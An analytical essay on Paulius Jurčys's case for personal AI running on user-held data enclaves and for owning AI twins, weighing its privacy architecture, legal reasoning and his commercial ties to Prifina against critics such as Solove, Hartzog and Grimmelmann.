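# Paulius Jurčys on personal AI and the ownership of personal data

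## Who Paulius Jurčys is and what personal AI means

Paulius Jurčys, who also publishes as Paul Jurcys, is a Lithuanian intellectual property lawyer. He argues that people should hold the data their devices and online accounts generate, own it as they own other property, and run artificial intelligence on it for their own benefit. The result would be personal AI, a system that a person controls and that answers or acts using that person's data. He has developed the proposal mostly in co-authored articles, and he co-founded a company, Prifina, to build the technology.

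### Career and commercial interest

Jurčys finished a master's degree in law at Vilnius University in 2006, then earned a second master's (2007) and a doctorate (2010) at Kyushu University in Japan. He received a master's from Harvard Law School in 2015, according to Vilnius University's staff page *Jurčys Paulius*. In a career interview, Vilnius University's *Ambition Is Key* (2024), he recalled that a gruesome murder file in a criminal law seminar put him off criminal practice, and that curiosity about where creativity comes from then led him to intellectual property. At Kyushu he worked on a problem of jurisdiction. A Japanese patent is valid only in Japan and an American one only in the United States, but the businesses that fight over patents operate internationally, so it is unclear which court should hear their disputes. After Harvard he worked briefly at Google, spent a year at a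 Tokyo law firm and moved to Silicon Valley.

He is now a senior lecturer at the Vilnius law faculty, where he teaches data privacy and copyright. He is also licensed to practise law in California and Lithuania and works as Senior IP Counsel at Vinted, an online marketplace for second-hand goods, according to The National Law Review's *Paul Jurcys*.

Jurčys and his co-founders started Prifina, a personal data company in San Francisco, in 2018, and his Copyright Society profile lists him as its chief privacy, data and AI officer. He therefore has a commercial interest in people accepting his argument. According to a December 2023 article by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, which Prifina republished in translation, consumers pay Prifina for a private cloud account that holds their data and pay developers for apps that run on it, while developers pay Prifina a commission for selling through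 its app store. Prifina also offers Speak to AI, a tool with which teachers and other experts make AI twins, meaning AI systems built from a person's data to represent that person's knowledge, manner or behaviour. Another co-founder, Valto Loikkanen, helped write the main article on who should own such twins, and *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurčys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) uses Jurčys's own twin, "Paul AI", as one of its examples. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) discloses the connection by naming Prifina in its author note.

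### How the idea developed

Jurčys's legal claim predates his interest in AI. He was writing commentaries on the ownership of personal data in the summer of 2020, and in 2021 he, Donewald and colleagues made the scholarly case in *Ownership of User-Held Data*. They argued that individuals should own their user-held data, meaning the copies they gather from devices and services and keep where they control access. They thought property law would serve people better here than the rights that privacy statutes give them against companies. The abstract doesn't mention AI and describes the software that would run on the data only as "applications developed by third parties".

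In an interview with Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT, *'Things could drift toward Black Mirror'* (2026), Jurčys called ChatGPT's release the turning point because anyone could suddenly try the technology and find its limits. By March 2023 he had connected his older claim to the new tool, writing in *Can Everyone Train Their Own AI?*, a post on Prifina's blog, that the major condition for training a personal AI was access to one's own data and ownership of it. He used "train" loosely, since two Prifina products he described need a person's records but don't obviously require anyone to train a model. One was an avatar that looked energetic after good sleep and exercise and sluggish after a long working day. The other was a diary that could answer questions about how focused its owner had been before a meeting.

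In a July 2023 post, Jurčys called the rival to personal AI the "generalist assistant". In a 2024 Valentine's Day post for Prifina, he sorted assistants by function and asked what would make people trust one that knew so much about them.

In May 2025, Fenwick and colleagues returned to the argument in the law reviews. They discussed data portability, the legal right to obtain one's data from a service and move it elsewhere, and called for a broader freedom to gather all of one's data in a secure personal space. There the individual would have dominion over it, Jurčys's term for full control, which is stronger than a right to consent or opt out. That November, *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurčys, 2025) condensed the programme into principles for lawmakers. Individuals, rather than enterprises, should be the main stewards of personal data. Data should be private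 by default, so that nobody else can access it without the person's prior permission. The person should also have dominion over the data, with enforceable rights to exclude others and to benefit from its value.

A four-author draft of the article on AI twins was circulating by September 2024. Jurčys and colleagues posted a six-author preprint on 14 January 2026, and *Computer Law & Security Review* published a seven-author version, *Who owns my AI twin?* (Jurčys, Fenwick and colleagues, 2026), on 5 June 2026. The article's new step was to extend ownership from the data to the AI that someone builds with it. In the LRT interview the following month, Jurčys also worried about inequality. He said people can still master these tools quickly, but the gap between those who have them and those who do not could soon widen very fast.

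Jurčys and his co-authors argued for ownership before they were considering AI, so their argument has to be judged on its legal reasoning alone. The 2021 article left rather open the more practical question of what an ordinary person would do with a complete copy of their own data, and AI provides an answer.

### What makes an AI personal

Jurčys built the July 2023 post around a test question, "How did I sleep last night?" ChatGPT could not answer because it had no sleep records. Siri could not answer either, even though Apple makes both Siri and the watch that tracks sleep. Jurčys concluded that a personal AI needs both general knowledge from public sources and one particular person's records.

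In February 2024, Jurčys contrasted personal AI with ChatGPT and Alexa, which he described as serving many users without customisation or access to personal data. They answer general questions, set alarms and control devices in the home. A personal AI would draw on card payments, saved places in Google Maps and readings from a watch or ring. One of his examples is a travel adviser that would use the user's calendar to find when a holiday is possible, map history to identify restaurants and places the user has enjoyed or wants to see, and past Airbnb bookings to infer taste and budget. Different companies hold these records, and Jurčys blames that separation, along with current privacy regulation, for the lack of such advisers.

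A task agent is an AI system that carries out jobs for its user, such as buying concert tickets or booking appointments. Jurčys acknowledged in the same post that an agent might read the user's calendar, preferences and financial information to do these jobs. Jurčys and colleagues later distinguished agents from AI twins, saying that an agent has no identity of its own and does not represent a real individual. The labels "agent" and "personal AI" overlap more than the posts suggest, because "agent" describes what a system does, while "personal" describes whose data it uses and who controls it. An agent that buys tickets using the user's own data, under the user's control, would be a personal AI, but one that a ticket company runs for its customers would not.

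The definition has to include control because an assistant needs only access to the data to answer the sleep question. A large company could run an assistant on its own servers and connect it to a customer's watch. The assistant would answer the question, but the company would still decide what else happens to the data. Jurčys means to exclude this arrangement. In the July 2023 post, he describes an assistant that runs privately inside the user's own store of data, which Prifina calls a vault or a personal data cloud. The more general name is a personal data enclave, since the data may be in a private cloud account, on the person's own device, or in both.

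He does not expect generalist assistants to disappear. He guessed that a person would deal regularly with five, seven or ten digital agents, about as many as a manager has direct reports. Some would work with the user's own data in an "inner orbit", and others would be generalists without access to it. Someone with a stomach ache, for example, would ask their main personal AI, which would pass the question and what they had already said to a personal AI doctor.

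### Top-down and bottom-up

Jurčys described two routes to such a system. On the top-down route, a company starts with software and markets it to everyone as a helper or companion. His examples were Pi, the chatbot from the start-up Inflection AI, and the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E. The bottom-up route starts with a sensor. A runner's tracker measures distance, heart rate and recovery, and a car logs acceleration, braking and engine performance. Developers then write AI applications that make those readings useful to the person who produced them. Both terms had come up at a Prifina event on 13 July 2023, where Aaron Mollin, chief executive of the fashion company Ichijiku, complained that most AI products felt detached from physical objects. Ichijiku was working with Prifina on luxury jackets containing sensors.

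Jurčys prefers the bottom-up route because most of what people must do each day, such as eating and sleeping, happens in the physical world, where a text assistant has no information unless somebody types it in. This seems right, though incomplete. He also predicted that every company on the top-down route would eventually have to connect its assistant to the user's own data, so the two routes would end in much the same place. But neither route determines who holds the data. A watchmaker can start with the sensor and still keep every reading in its own cloud. The bottom-up route leads to personal AI in Jurčys's sense only if the readings go to the wearer, and he complains that European law starts from the opposite assumption.

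### Data subject and data controller

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, the data controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, usually a company, and the data subject is the person the data is about. Data subjects have rights, for example to see their data or to take a copy elsewhere, and controllers have duties towards them. Jurčys objects that the person still has to approach the company and ask. "All the power sits with the data controller," he told LRT. Fenwick and colleagues argue more carefully that individuals have some control, but that it is partial, often illusory, and ultimately subject to negotiation with the controller.

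In surveys, most people express concern about where their data goes, yet they give it to firms they say they don't trust. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. Fenwick and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that people lack practical tools for doing anything else. It matters whether this is right. If people hand over data mainly because they think the service is worth it, or because managing data is tedious, many will leave a better tool unused.

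Jurčys (2025) made the complaint for a general audience in *A New Social Contract. Reclaiming Ownership of Our Data*, using examples from daily life. One is a new Mitsubishi Outlander that shows a message at every start stating that Mitsubishi collects all the vehicle's data for product development and research, and that a driver who wants to limit this must press a button. The wording of the message comes from his account, but the company's own notices support the substance. Mitsubishi Motors' *Privacy Statement* (2024), which covers Canada, lists how a person drives, maintenance data and GPS location among the things the car's device can record. "All" may be too strong, because the Canadian statement concerns connected services on certain models, and in Europe, according to Mitsubishi Motors' *Connected Vehicle Services* page, collection is tied to the use of those services and varies with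 the subscription.

Another example fits the complaint less well. The actress Scarlett Johansson declined to record a voice for ChatGPT, and OpenAI then released one that sounded much like hers. Jurčys dates this to autumn 2024, but it happened in May. He says OpenAI used a different actress. Releasing the voice may well have wronged Johansson, but no company was holding or processing her data, so dominion over her data would not have helped her.

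The LinkedIn example is the most useful because later events partly tested the complaint. Jurčys writes that in September 2024 LinkedIn quietly updated its terms and announced that it would use members' posts and profiles to improve its AI models, and that many of its 930 million users felt betrayed. 404 Media's *LinkedIn Is Training AI on User Data Before Updating Its Terms* reported on 18 September that the company was already using the data before it changed the terms, which is worse than what Jurčys describes. Fortune (2024) added that LinkedIn had opted in hundreds of millions of users without specifically telling them.

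But Jurčys's essay does not mention that those users lived outside the European Union and the United Kingdom. LinkedIn said at the time that it was not enabling such training on data from members in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, according to heise online's *Microsoft subsidiary*. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had raised concerns. In *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024), it welcomed confirmation that LinkedIn had "suspended" training on UK users' information, which suggests that some training had already begun. So the law that Jurčys calls limited and ineffective seems to have been keeping LinkedIn from training on the data of the essay's Lithuanian readers.

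In September 2025, three months after the essay appeared, the ICO reported that LinkedIn would resume its plans in the UK, with clearer information, a simpler way to object and more time to do so. In Iceland, which belongs to the European Economic Area, the government portal Ísland.is (2025) told users in *LinkedIn begins training its artificial intelligence model on users personal data* that training would start on 3 November unless they changed their settings. European data protection law had thus delayed the training by about a year and made it easier to opt out. It had not required LinkedIn to ask people to opt in, which is the change Jurčys wants. Holding a personal copy of the data would not have brought about that change either, since LinkedIn would still have had its own copy.

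## How AI would run on data the person holds, and what that protects

Companies keep the data they collect, so the design Jurčys and his co-authors propose begins with a second copy. A person obtains their records from services such as Google Maps and Amazon, adds the readings from watches and other sensors, and puts everything in an enclave. Fenwick and colleagues describe a "software robot" inside the enclave that converts the records into a common format. This helps because companies usually answer a request for data with a JSON file, a structured text format that few people other than programmers can use.

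Applications then run where the data is. A fitness app usually sends readings to its maker's servers for analysis. In this design, the person installs the app in the enclave, where it analyses the readings and leaves the result. The authors give one example of an app that compares a viewer's heart rate with the films they watch on Netflix, which neither the smartwatch maker nor Netflix could do with its own data alone. An outside app must justify its need for the data and get permission before accessing it. For this rule, the authors cite *My Data, My Terms*, a 2020 proposal for personal data licences by Jurčys and three co-authors.

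Getting the copy is the least certain step. The GDPR's portability right covers only data that the person "provided" to a service, and Fenwick and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a company must supply a continuous feed or just one file. The EU's Data Act covers connected devices such as a watch, but not online services. Jurčys and colleagues say that an AI twin needs continuous access to data to reflect the person's present state. If its owner fills the enclave by hand once a year, it won't have last night's data. The design is meant to free people from asking companies for things, but it depends on those companies' cooperation or on stronger portability law.

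### Consent, pods and the number of links

Fenwick and colleagues compare the enclave with two existing approaches. Under consent and opt-out, the model behind the GDPR and California's privacy law, each service keeps the data. The person can agree or object to its use, ask for a copy, or tell one service to send the data to another, but has to find their own place to store it all.

The other approach is built around companies. It includes Gaia-X, a European project for sharing data between businesses, and the data pod, a personal store that is separate from the apps that use it. Inrupt, the start-up of web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, supplies pods to organisations, which offer them to customers or citizens. In a BBC trial, users gathered their viewing and listening history from the BBC and services such as Spotify, and the BBC used it to tailor programmes to them. In Flanders, Inrupt and the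 regional government worked on pods that would let citizens report a change of address to all departments at once.

Fenwick and colleagues reasonably object that people will end up with several pods from different organisations, each holding another copy of their profile. They also say that data in a pod appears to be accessible by default, but their support for this is thin. In the InfoWorld article they cite, Osmar Olivo writes that people can revoke access to most classes of data, and that some organisations must have access for compliance. Fenwick and colleagues' own paper says that pods let people consent before a service gets access, which is close to the rule they want for the enclave. Pods and the enclave differ more clearly in who sets up the store and for whose benefit.

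They also make a security argument. If every service exchanges data with every other, *n* services need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each service connects to *n* − 1 others and each link joins two services. Three services need 3 links, four need 6 and seven need 21. The authors then ask how portability could work for a consumer with eighty services, which would need 3,160 links, though they don't give that total. If each service connects only to an enclave in the middle, eighty services need 80 links.

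This comparison overstates the enclave's advantage. Few people want their bank to exchange data with their running app, so the real number of links would be far below 3,160, and a single pod would also need only eighty. Fewer links also mean fewer places to break in, but they don't reduce the loss from a break-in. A thief who gets into the enclave gets everything at once, whereas one who taps the link between the bank and the running app gets at most what those two companies hold. The eighty services also still have their own copies of the data, so the enclave adds a target without removing any unless the person gets the services to delete those copies.

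### What it means to train an AI on your data

A personal AI needs a base model, a general-purpose AI model that usually comes from a large developer. There are two common ways to add one person's data to it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on that data, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. With retrieval, software searches the person's records for material relevant to a question and gives it to the model along with the question, without changing the weights.

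For Jurčys's test question, "How did I sleep last night?", retrieval is the obvious choice. The software finds last night's sleep record, and the model uses it to write an answer. A fine-tuned model would need new training every morning and might still give the wrong figure, because fine-tuning is better at teaching a model patterns than individual facts. Fine-tuning suits things that change slowly, such as how someone writes.

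Jurčys uses "train" loosely in the March 2023 post, and so does Prifina's marketing. Prifina's *Your Personal AI Twin for Data Ownership*, an undated promotional page, includes a step called "Train Your AI Twin" but doesn't explain what the training involves. In the 2026 article, Jurčys and colleagues mention fine-tuning and retrieval in a footnote, then say the technical method is irrelevant because different methods can produce the same twin and today's methods will soon be out of date.

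That is reasonable if the aim is a legal definition that will last, but the method affects privacy. A fine-tuned model can reproduce pieces of its training data, so anyone who obtains the weights may obtain some of the data. Deleting the original record doesn't remove it from the weights. With retrieval, deleting a record makes it unavailable to the model, but whoever runs the model can see the records sent with each question.

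### How much one person's data can do

One person produces very little data by the standards of AI training, but it seems to be enough to imitate their writing. The researchers behind PersonalAI, an EU-funded project in Austria, describe their preliminary PanzaMail study on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research. They report that models fine-tuned on as few as 50 to 100 of a user's emails wrote text that closely followed the user's own. They also say their method cuts the computing required by more than 90%, which brings it within reach of ordinary hardware. However, imitating someone's emails is a fairly narrow test.

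Predicting what a person thinks is harder. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built an AI agent from each transcript. Jurčys and colleagues report that the agents reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. This score is relative, so if someone gives the same answer 80% of the time when they repeat a survey, an agent that scores 85% gets 68% of the answers right. Jurčys and colleagues also say that Park's team "trained" the agents, but the team actually gave an existing model the interview transcript along with each question, which is much closer to retrieval than to fine-tuning.

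A sleep assistant's task is much easier than that of an agent that must predict its owner's opinions, because the assistant only has to look up a record.

### Who can see how you slept

If the watch passes last night's readings to a phone that holds both the enclave and a small model, the phone finds the record and generates the answer itself. Nobody else needs to see the question, the record or the answer. The watch's manufacturer may still have its own copy of the readings if the watch also sends them to the company's servers. The user gives up some capability, because a phone can't run the largest models.

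Prifina's version puts the data and the apps on a rented computer. For its Pri-AI beta, Prifina promises each user a "personal AI cloud computer" that only they can access, and says that no data leaves it without their consent. If the base model runs there too, neither the model's developer nor the app makers need to see the sleep record. But the cloud operator could in principle read the data, because it is normally unencrypted in memory while the model works on it. Some hardware can shield memory from the operator, but Prifina doesn't mention using any in its answer about Pri-AI's security.

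Jurčys and colleagues write that the person's access keys make it impossible for third parties to reach the data. In the same article, they say the platform remains "deeply integrated" into a twin's functioning, and they worry that the platform could cut the owner off. The keys may well keep third parties out, but the owner still depends on the platform.

An enclave could also call a model that a developer hosts on its own servers. The app would find the sleep record and send it with the question. The developer can then see the record and may keep it for as long as the developer's terms and the law allow. The private-by-default rule doesn't prevent this if the person agreed to it when they installed the app. Over months of questions, the developer could receive much of what the enclave contains.

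On CORDIS, the PersonalAI researchers propose a compromise in which their system would handle simple requests on the device and remove sensitive information from harder ones before sending them to a cloud model. The sleep question would stay on the phone. But if someone asked why they had slept badly since changing their medication, the model would need the sensitive information to answer.

The privacy claim is therefore strongest when the model runs on the person's phone. It also holds in a private cloud if the operator is honest or technically unable to see the data, but it largely fails with a hosted model. Jurčys and his co-authors have the phone and the private cloud in mind. A company could still advertise "user-held data" while sending every question to someone else's servers, so a buyer would need to ask where the model runs.

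Even the phone protects only the copy of the data stored on it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's point that companies can use algorithms to predict sensitive facts people never disclosed, such as a pregnancy. A shop can try this with its own sales records, without access to the enclave.

The enclave also contains other people's information, such as emails they wrote to its owner. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on whether the flow of information follows the norms of the setting it came from. A friend who described an illness in an email may not expect an AI to use that information, even if only the recipient controls the AI.

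### Whether control makes people freer

Fenwick and colleagues also argue that the enclave would increase autonomy. They say that personal data has become part of people's identity and projects, and that people pursue those projects better when they can take their data with them. At present they can take it only by asking companies, largely on the companies' terms, but an enclave would let them decide for themselves.

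The claim that personal data is part of who a person is is the most ambitious part of the argument and the least necessary. A runner who wants to show a new coach ten years of training records benefits from having them, whether or not they are part of who she is. The argument depends more on the assumption that people who get control of their data will use it well enough to end up better off.

Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control*, reject that assumption. They say people can't manage their data across so many organisations or learn enough to judge the risks of sharing it. People also give control away when companies tempt them. They predict that if the law gave people property rights in their data, companies would get them to "trade those rights for trinkets". When harm follows, people often blame themselves, and the companies continue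 as before.

Solove and Hartzog draw much of this from Kafka, whose characters submit to authorities without being forced. Fiction can't show how common such behaviour is, but some of the research they cite gives more direct evidence. In one study, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that technology designed to give people more control over their information led them to reveal more of it. An enclave could have the same effect if its owners feel safe enough to keep records they otherwise wouldn't.

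Solove and Hartzog want the law to restrict what organisations may collect, use and disclose, rather than leave this to individuals. Solove has since returned to the argument in the Wall Street Journal. According to Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), he wants companies held accountable much as food and drug companies are, through measures such as strict data minimisation, fiduciary duties and liability for negligent design.

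Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen answered the Kafka article in a 2025 comment, *The Future of Privacy Law?* The two sides agree on a good deal. Jurčys and colleagues cite the comment when they say that existing privacy rights offer only an illusion of control, and elsewhere they cite Solove and Hartzog for much the same point. But Solove and Hartzog conclude that the law should rely less on individual control, while Jurčys and his co-authors conclude that individuals need far more of it.

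The enclave meets part of the objection. If a person does nothing, the copy of their data in the enclave stays private, whereas an opt-out system would share their data. The enclave can also spare people some decisions, because they needn't work out what an app's maker will do with data that the maker never receives.

An app that wants to take data out of a person's enclave has to ask, but people may approve the request as readily as they accept cookies. A shop might offer a discount in return for a year of purchase history, which is the sort of trade Solove and Hartzog expect. Prifina plans for such trades. According to the Sitra profile that Prifina republished, owners can share data with companies or researchers, free or for a fee. To find out whether data that is private by default stays private when people get these offers, researchers would have to observe what people with enclaves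 do.

Lawmakers could adopt both remedies, giving people better access to their data and forbidding some uses of it even when people consent. The fiduciary duties Solove proposes would be useful even for an assistant running inside an enclave, because keeping data private doesn't make an assistant trustworthy.

### A private assistant can still be wrong or disloyal

Keeping data private doesn't ensure that an AI companion will act in its user's best interests. In his Valentine's Day post, Jurčys asked how people could ensure this, but he left the question open. He noted that trust would depend on the AI's reliability, accuracy and decision-making as well as on privacy and security.

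A sleep assistant that runs entirely on a phone can give a wrong answer even if no data leaks. The watch only estimates sleep, and may count an hour of lying still in bed as sleep. The software may retrieve records from the wrong night, or the model may attribute poor sleep to late coffee when no record mentions any.

The app's maker could also be disloyal to users. Suppose a mattress company pays the maker to have the app recommend its mattress after every bad night. The app can do that inside the enclave without sending out any data. Privacy might make the arrangement harder to detect, since outsiders can't see what the app tells each user. A fiduciary duty would address this by obliging the maker to put the user's interests first. Independent testing would also help, and it would catch some of the app's errors.

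### What Prifina has built

Prifina's early products followed the design fairly closely. Prifina offered Pri-AI as a chatbot that would answer questions using data from a user's sensors, purchases, social media and travel records. According to the Sitra profile, the company was also about to launch a diary app at the end of 2023 that would write entries from the phone's location data, pictures and calendar. The diary's data would stay on the phone at first, and Prifina would gradually offer its cloud as another storage option. Users who accepted would move from the most private arrangement to one that required them to trust an operator.

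On its promotional page, Prifina now promises local processing, end-to-end encryption and budgeting advice "without sharing bank details". It doesn't say where the base model runs, so a customer can't tell from these promises who could see the data.

In a summer 2024 newsletter, Prifina promoted a different kind of service, Speak to AI. It makes "knowledge twins" from experts' publications, talks and course materials, and other people can question them. Fenwick and colleagues close their article by inviting readers to question the twins of Jurčys and Fenwick. The experts have chosen to make these twins available, so the service needn't break the private-by-default rule. But much of the material is already public, and the people asking the questions are not the owner. The popularity of knowledge twins is therefore weak evidence that people want a private enclave for their health and bank records,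 or could run one safely.

Vilnius University, where Jurčys teaches, has used the twins with students. In the same newsletter, Prifina reported that professors had replaced office hours with round-the-clock access to their twins, and that students had learned critical thinking, become more literate in AI and felt less stress and anxiety. Prifina didn't say how many students took part or how stress was measured, and it gave no comparison group. These claims are a company's account of its own product, and they don't show that students learned more with a twin than they would have without one. Jurčys and eight co-authors have since written a paper, *Personal AI Twins in Legal Education* (2025).

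## Whether people can own their data and the AI built from it

Most legal scholars in Europe and the United States have rejected the idea that anyone can own data, as Jurčys and colleagues acknowledge in their article on AI twins. One reason is that "data" can mean any information at all, and a court can't protect an asset unless it knows where the asset begins and ends. The authors think the enclave solves this problem. Their argument, which builds on the 2021 article, has five steps:

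1. A person can own an asset if it has clear boundaries, the person alone controls it, and it has value to them.
2. The data in an enclave has clear boundaries, because it is whatever the enclave contains at a given time.
3. The person alone controls it, because only they have the access keys.
4. It has value to them.
5. The law should therefore recognise it as their property.

The authors limit the claim to the copies in the enclave. A runner who downloads her records from a fitness company would own her copy, but under this argument she would have no claim to the company's. The limit makes the argument much easier to defend, because a property right in all information about oneself might let a politician stop a newspaper from printing his voting record.

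The first step needs more support. The authors trace the three conditions to Roman law and introduce them as requirements for ownership, but then argue as if meeting them were enough. A memorised PIN meets all three, since it has clear boundaries, only one person controls it, and it is valuable to that person, yet nobody owns the number. The authors therefore also need a reason for the law to grant ownership. They argue that an owner who gets the economic benefits of an asset and bears its costs has an incentive to look after it. This is plausible for an enclave, since people are more likely to build up ten years of records if they are sure of keeping them.

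A bigger difficulty is that companies also meet the three conditions. Google stores its copy of a user's location history on its own servers, controls access to it, and finds it valuable. If the conditions are enough, Google owns its copy too. Jurčys and colleagues resist this by saying that personal data inherently belongs to the individual, who has a stronger claim than the companies that collect it. But that is a different argument, because it depends on whom the data comes from rather than who holds it, and it would apply to far more data than the enclave holds.

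### What people say their data is worth

Fenwick and colleagues cite a survey of Americans by Winegar and Sunstein (2019), *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, as evidence of the value of personal data and in support of their view that people want full dominion over it. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to protect their data but would demand $80 to give others access to it. People often ask more for something they have than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Because the gap here is so large, Winegar and Sunstein call it a "superendowment effect".

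Even $5 would satisfy the value condition. The gap between the two prices matters more, because it affects who should have the right at the start. Jurčys and colleagues mention the Coase theorem, which holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs almost nothing, resources end up in efficient use whoever owns them first. The survey suggests that for data, the outcome does depend on who has the right first. Suppose one person's data is worth $20 a month to a company. If the person starts with the right to keep it private, the company won't pay the $80 the person wants, so the data stays private. If the company starts with the right to use it, the person won't pay more than $5 to stop the company, so it keeps using the data.

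This is a good reason to give people the first say, but it isn't yet a reason to call that say property, because a privacy statute could equally require companies to get permission. The prices also come from a survey, and the same people may give away their shopping history for a discount card. Solove, in *Privacy as Property?*, doubts that anyone can price their data sensibly, since the harm depends on what companies later combine it with and how they use it. Both figures also concern other people's access to data, so they don't measure the value of having one's own copy, which is the asset the authors want the law to recognise.

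### From the data to the AI twin

The AI twin article describes four stages of "twinning", each reproducing more of the person than the last. For a university lecturer, the first stage, imitation, would mean a system that copies surface features such as his voice, for which the authors say fifteen to twenty seconds of speech is enough. In the second, simulation, the system models his thinking so that it can answer a student's question roughly as he would. In the third, emulation, the twin acts for him, perhaps by answering his email and agreeing to extend a deadline. The fourth, replication, would try to preserve his identity and values as a whole, possibly after his death. The authors call this stage aspirational and ethically fraught. They expect twins to move between stages as they gain data and autonomy, so a twin's legal classification may not suit it for long.

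The authors use an image from the Japanese anime *Ghost in the Shell* to decide who should own a twin. The "ghost" is the person's data, and the "shell" is the software and infrastructure that run on it. A twin needs both, but the authors consider the ghost decisive because the shell can change with each generation of technology, an empty data vault is worth nothing, and only the data makes one twin different from another. They contrast this with a video-game character, which they describe, using illustrative figures, as about 90% shell and 10% ghost. They conclude that whoever owns the data should own the twin.

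An empty vault may be worthless, but lecture notes can't answer questions without a model either. The point about replacement is stronger. If the lecturer moves his notes to a new model, the result is still a twin of him, but if someone replaces his notes with a colleague's, it isn't. However, this shows whom the twin represents, not who owns it, just as being the subject of a portrait doesn't make the sitter its owner.

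DigiDan, one of the authors' own examples, is a language model that Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It represents Dennett, but it didn't come from data in an enclave that he controlled, so the five-step argument doesn't make it his. The same goes for a voice clone that a stranger makes from a recorded lecture. To protect people from such unwanted twins, the law would need to require their consent. The authors also support a consent rule, but it doesn't depend on ownership.

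### A group chat, a fine-tuned model and a closed account

Solove objects to data ownership partly because so much data is about several people. If Jack sells Jill a copy of *War and Peace*, the fact of the sale is information about both of them. Project DISCO's *Self-Own*, an industry blog post, asks whether each person in a group chat could sell the messages alone or would need everyone's agreement. The same question would arise if three friends each saved a copy of their group chat in their own enclave.

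Limiting ownership to copies answers part of this well. Each friend can own one copy of the chat, much as someone who receives a letter owns the paper it is written on. The appeal to origin works less well, because if data belongs to the person it comes from, each friend owns only their own messages and nobody owns a whole conversation. But owning a copy doesn't settle whether its owner may build a twin from it, since the chat contains other people's information, as an inbox does, so the friends would still need privacy law or at least some consideration for each other.

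In the second case, a person fine-tunes a developer's base model on their own emails. Jurčys and colleagues say the technical method doesn't matter, but here it affects what the person can own. With retrieval, the emails stay separate from the model, so the person can own the emails while the developer owns the model. Some kinds of fine-tuning also store the changes in a small separate file, which the person could keep. But if the training changes weights throughout the model, nobody can separate the personal part from the developer's part.

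The authors appeal to Roman law. Under Justinian, if someone made a new thing from another person's material, the owner of the material kept it if it could be turned back into that material, like a silver cup. Otherwise the maker owned it, like wine made from someone else's grapes. Fine-tuned weights are more like the wine. Someone who fine-tunes a model with a rented tool could still claim to own the twin as its maker, but that claim wouldn't depend on who owned the data. They would also need the developer's permission to use the base model. Some developers publish their weights under licences that allow this, while others keep the model, including the fine-tuned version, on their own servers.

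The third case is a provider that closes the account on which a twin runs. Jurčys and colleagues note that someone who buys a mechanical watch no longer needs its maker, while someone who buys a fitness tracker still relies on the maker's app to read the data. But a twin's owner depends on the platform every time anyone uses the twin. They conclude that the platform "cannot and should not unilaterally sever the connection" between a person and their twin, because ownership would otherwise be illusory.

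"Should not" is a demand, and "cannot" is untrue of any platform that hosts the twin on its own servers. The argument, however, requires that people already have exclusive control. If they will have it only after the law recognises them as owners, it can't be the reason for recognising them.

The best reply is that nobody's control over anything is complete. If a thief takes a car, the driver still owns it, because the law requires only ordinary control and then protects it. But a thief has no right to the car, whereas a platform's terms may well allow it to close an account. Jurčys and colleagues therefore need a law that overrides those terms, and legislators could pass one without deciding who owns the twin. The argument is much stronger for a twin that runs entirely on the person's own device, because the person already has nearly exclusive control of it.

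### A narrower right to one's own copy

Grimmelmann and Mulligan, in *Data Property* (2023), defend a more modest kind of ownership. On their theory, people possess data when they control at least one copy of it, even if that copy is on somebody else's computer. Wrongfully depriving them of their last copy is the same kind of wrong as destroying their car. Deleting one of several copies is a lesser wrong, which matters if it makes the data harder to use.

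Their main example resembles the closed account. Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent, leased computer equipment from the insurer Nationwide and kept his personal emails and customer data on its system. When Nationwide ended his contract, it took back the equipment and cut off his access. In 2007, New York's highest court held that he could sue for conversion, the civil wrong of taking or destroying another person's property, even though the machines belonged to Nationwide. The Arkansas Supreme Court has also accepted such claims for electronic documents, but courts in Tennessee and Georgia have refused them.

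Grimmelmann and Mulligan compare a cloud provider to someone who looks after another person's belongings. The provider must take ordinary care of the data and let the customer export a copy, but it needn't store the data forever. If a platform closed the lecturer's account, he could recover his notes and recordings, though the platform wouldn't have to keep his twin running. This is less than Jurčys and colleagues want, but it might let him rebuild the twin elsewhere. Contracts could weaken this protection. Dropbox tells customers their files are theirs, but in its terms it tries to exclude liability for losing them.

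The theory gives people no new rights over information about them that others hold. If hackers steal a patient's file from a doctor's cloud account, only the doctor has a property claim, however intimate the contents. The patient has to rely on privacy law. Grimmelmann and Mulligan also accept that companies have property in the copies they control, as the three conditions seemed to imply. American courts have given little support to a broader right based on whom the data is about. New York Law Journal's *You Are the Product But Do You Own the Data* (2025) mentions a few cases in which courts found no property interest in personal data, including *Low v. LinkedIn* in 2012.

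I think this narrower theory is the better foundation for what the five-step argument can establish.

### What ownership does after consent

In *Beyond Data Ownership* (2021), Cofone says that most people who call for data ownership are asking for a particular rule about transfers. Under a "property rule", others can take something only if its holder agrees to the price. Under a "liability rule", they can take it without consent but must pay an amount set by a court, as when a driver wrecks someone's car. Under an "inalienability rule", nobody can transfer it at all; for example, a contract to sell an organ is void. Data ownership usually means a property rule, so it relies on consent and has the weaknesses of consent that Solove and Hartzog describe. People also often have to accept a company's terms or go without the service.

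Cofone also objects that a property rule does not cover inferred data. A company may pay someone a little for each of several harmless facts, but owe nothing for the sensitive fact it infers from them. It can also use data from some people to draw conclusions about similar people who sold it nothing. Jurčys and colleagues can reply that a right to one's own copy was never meant to prevent this. That is fair, but ownership then leaves a large part of the privacy problem to other laws.

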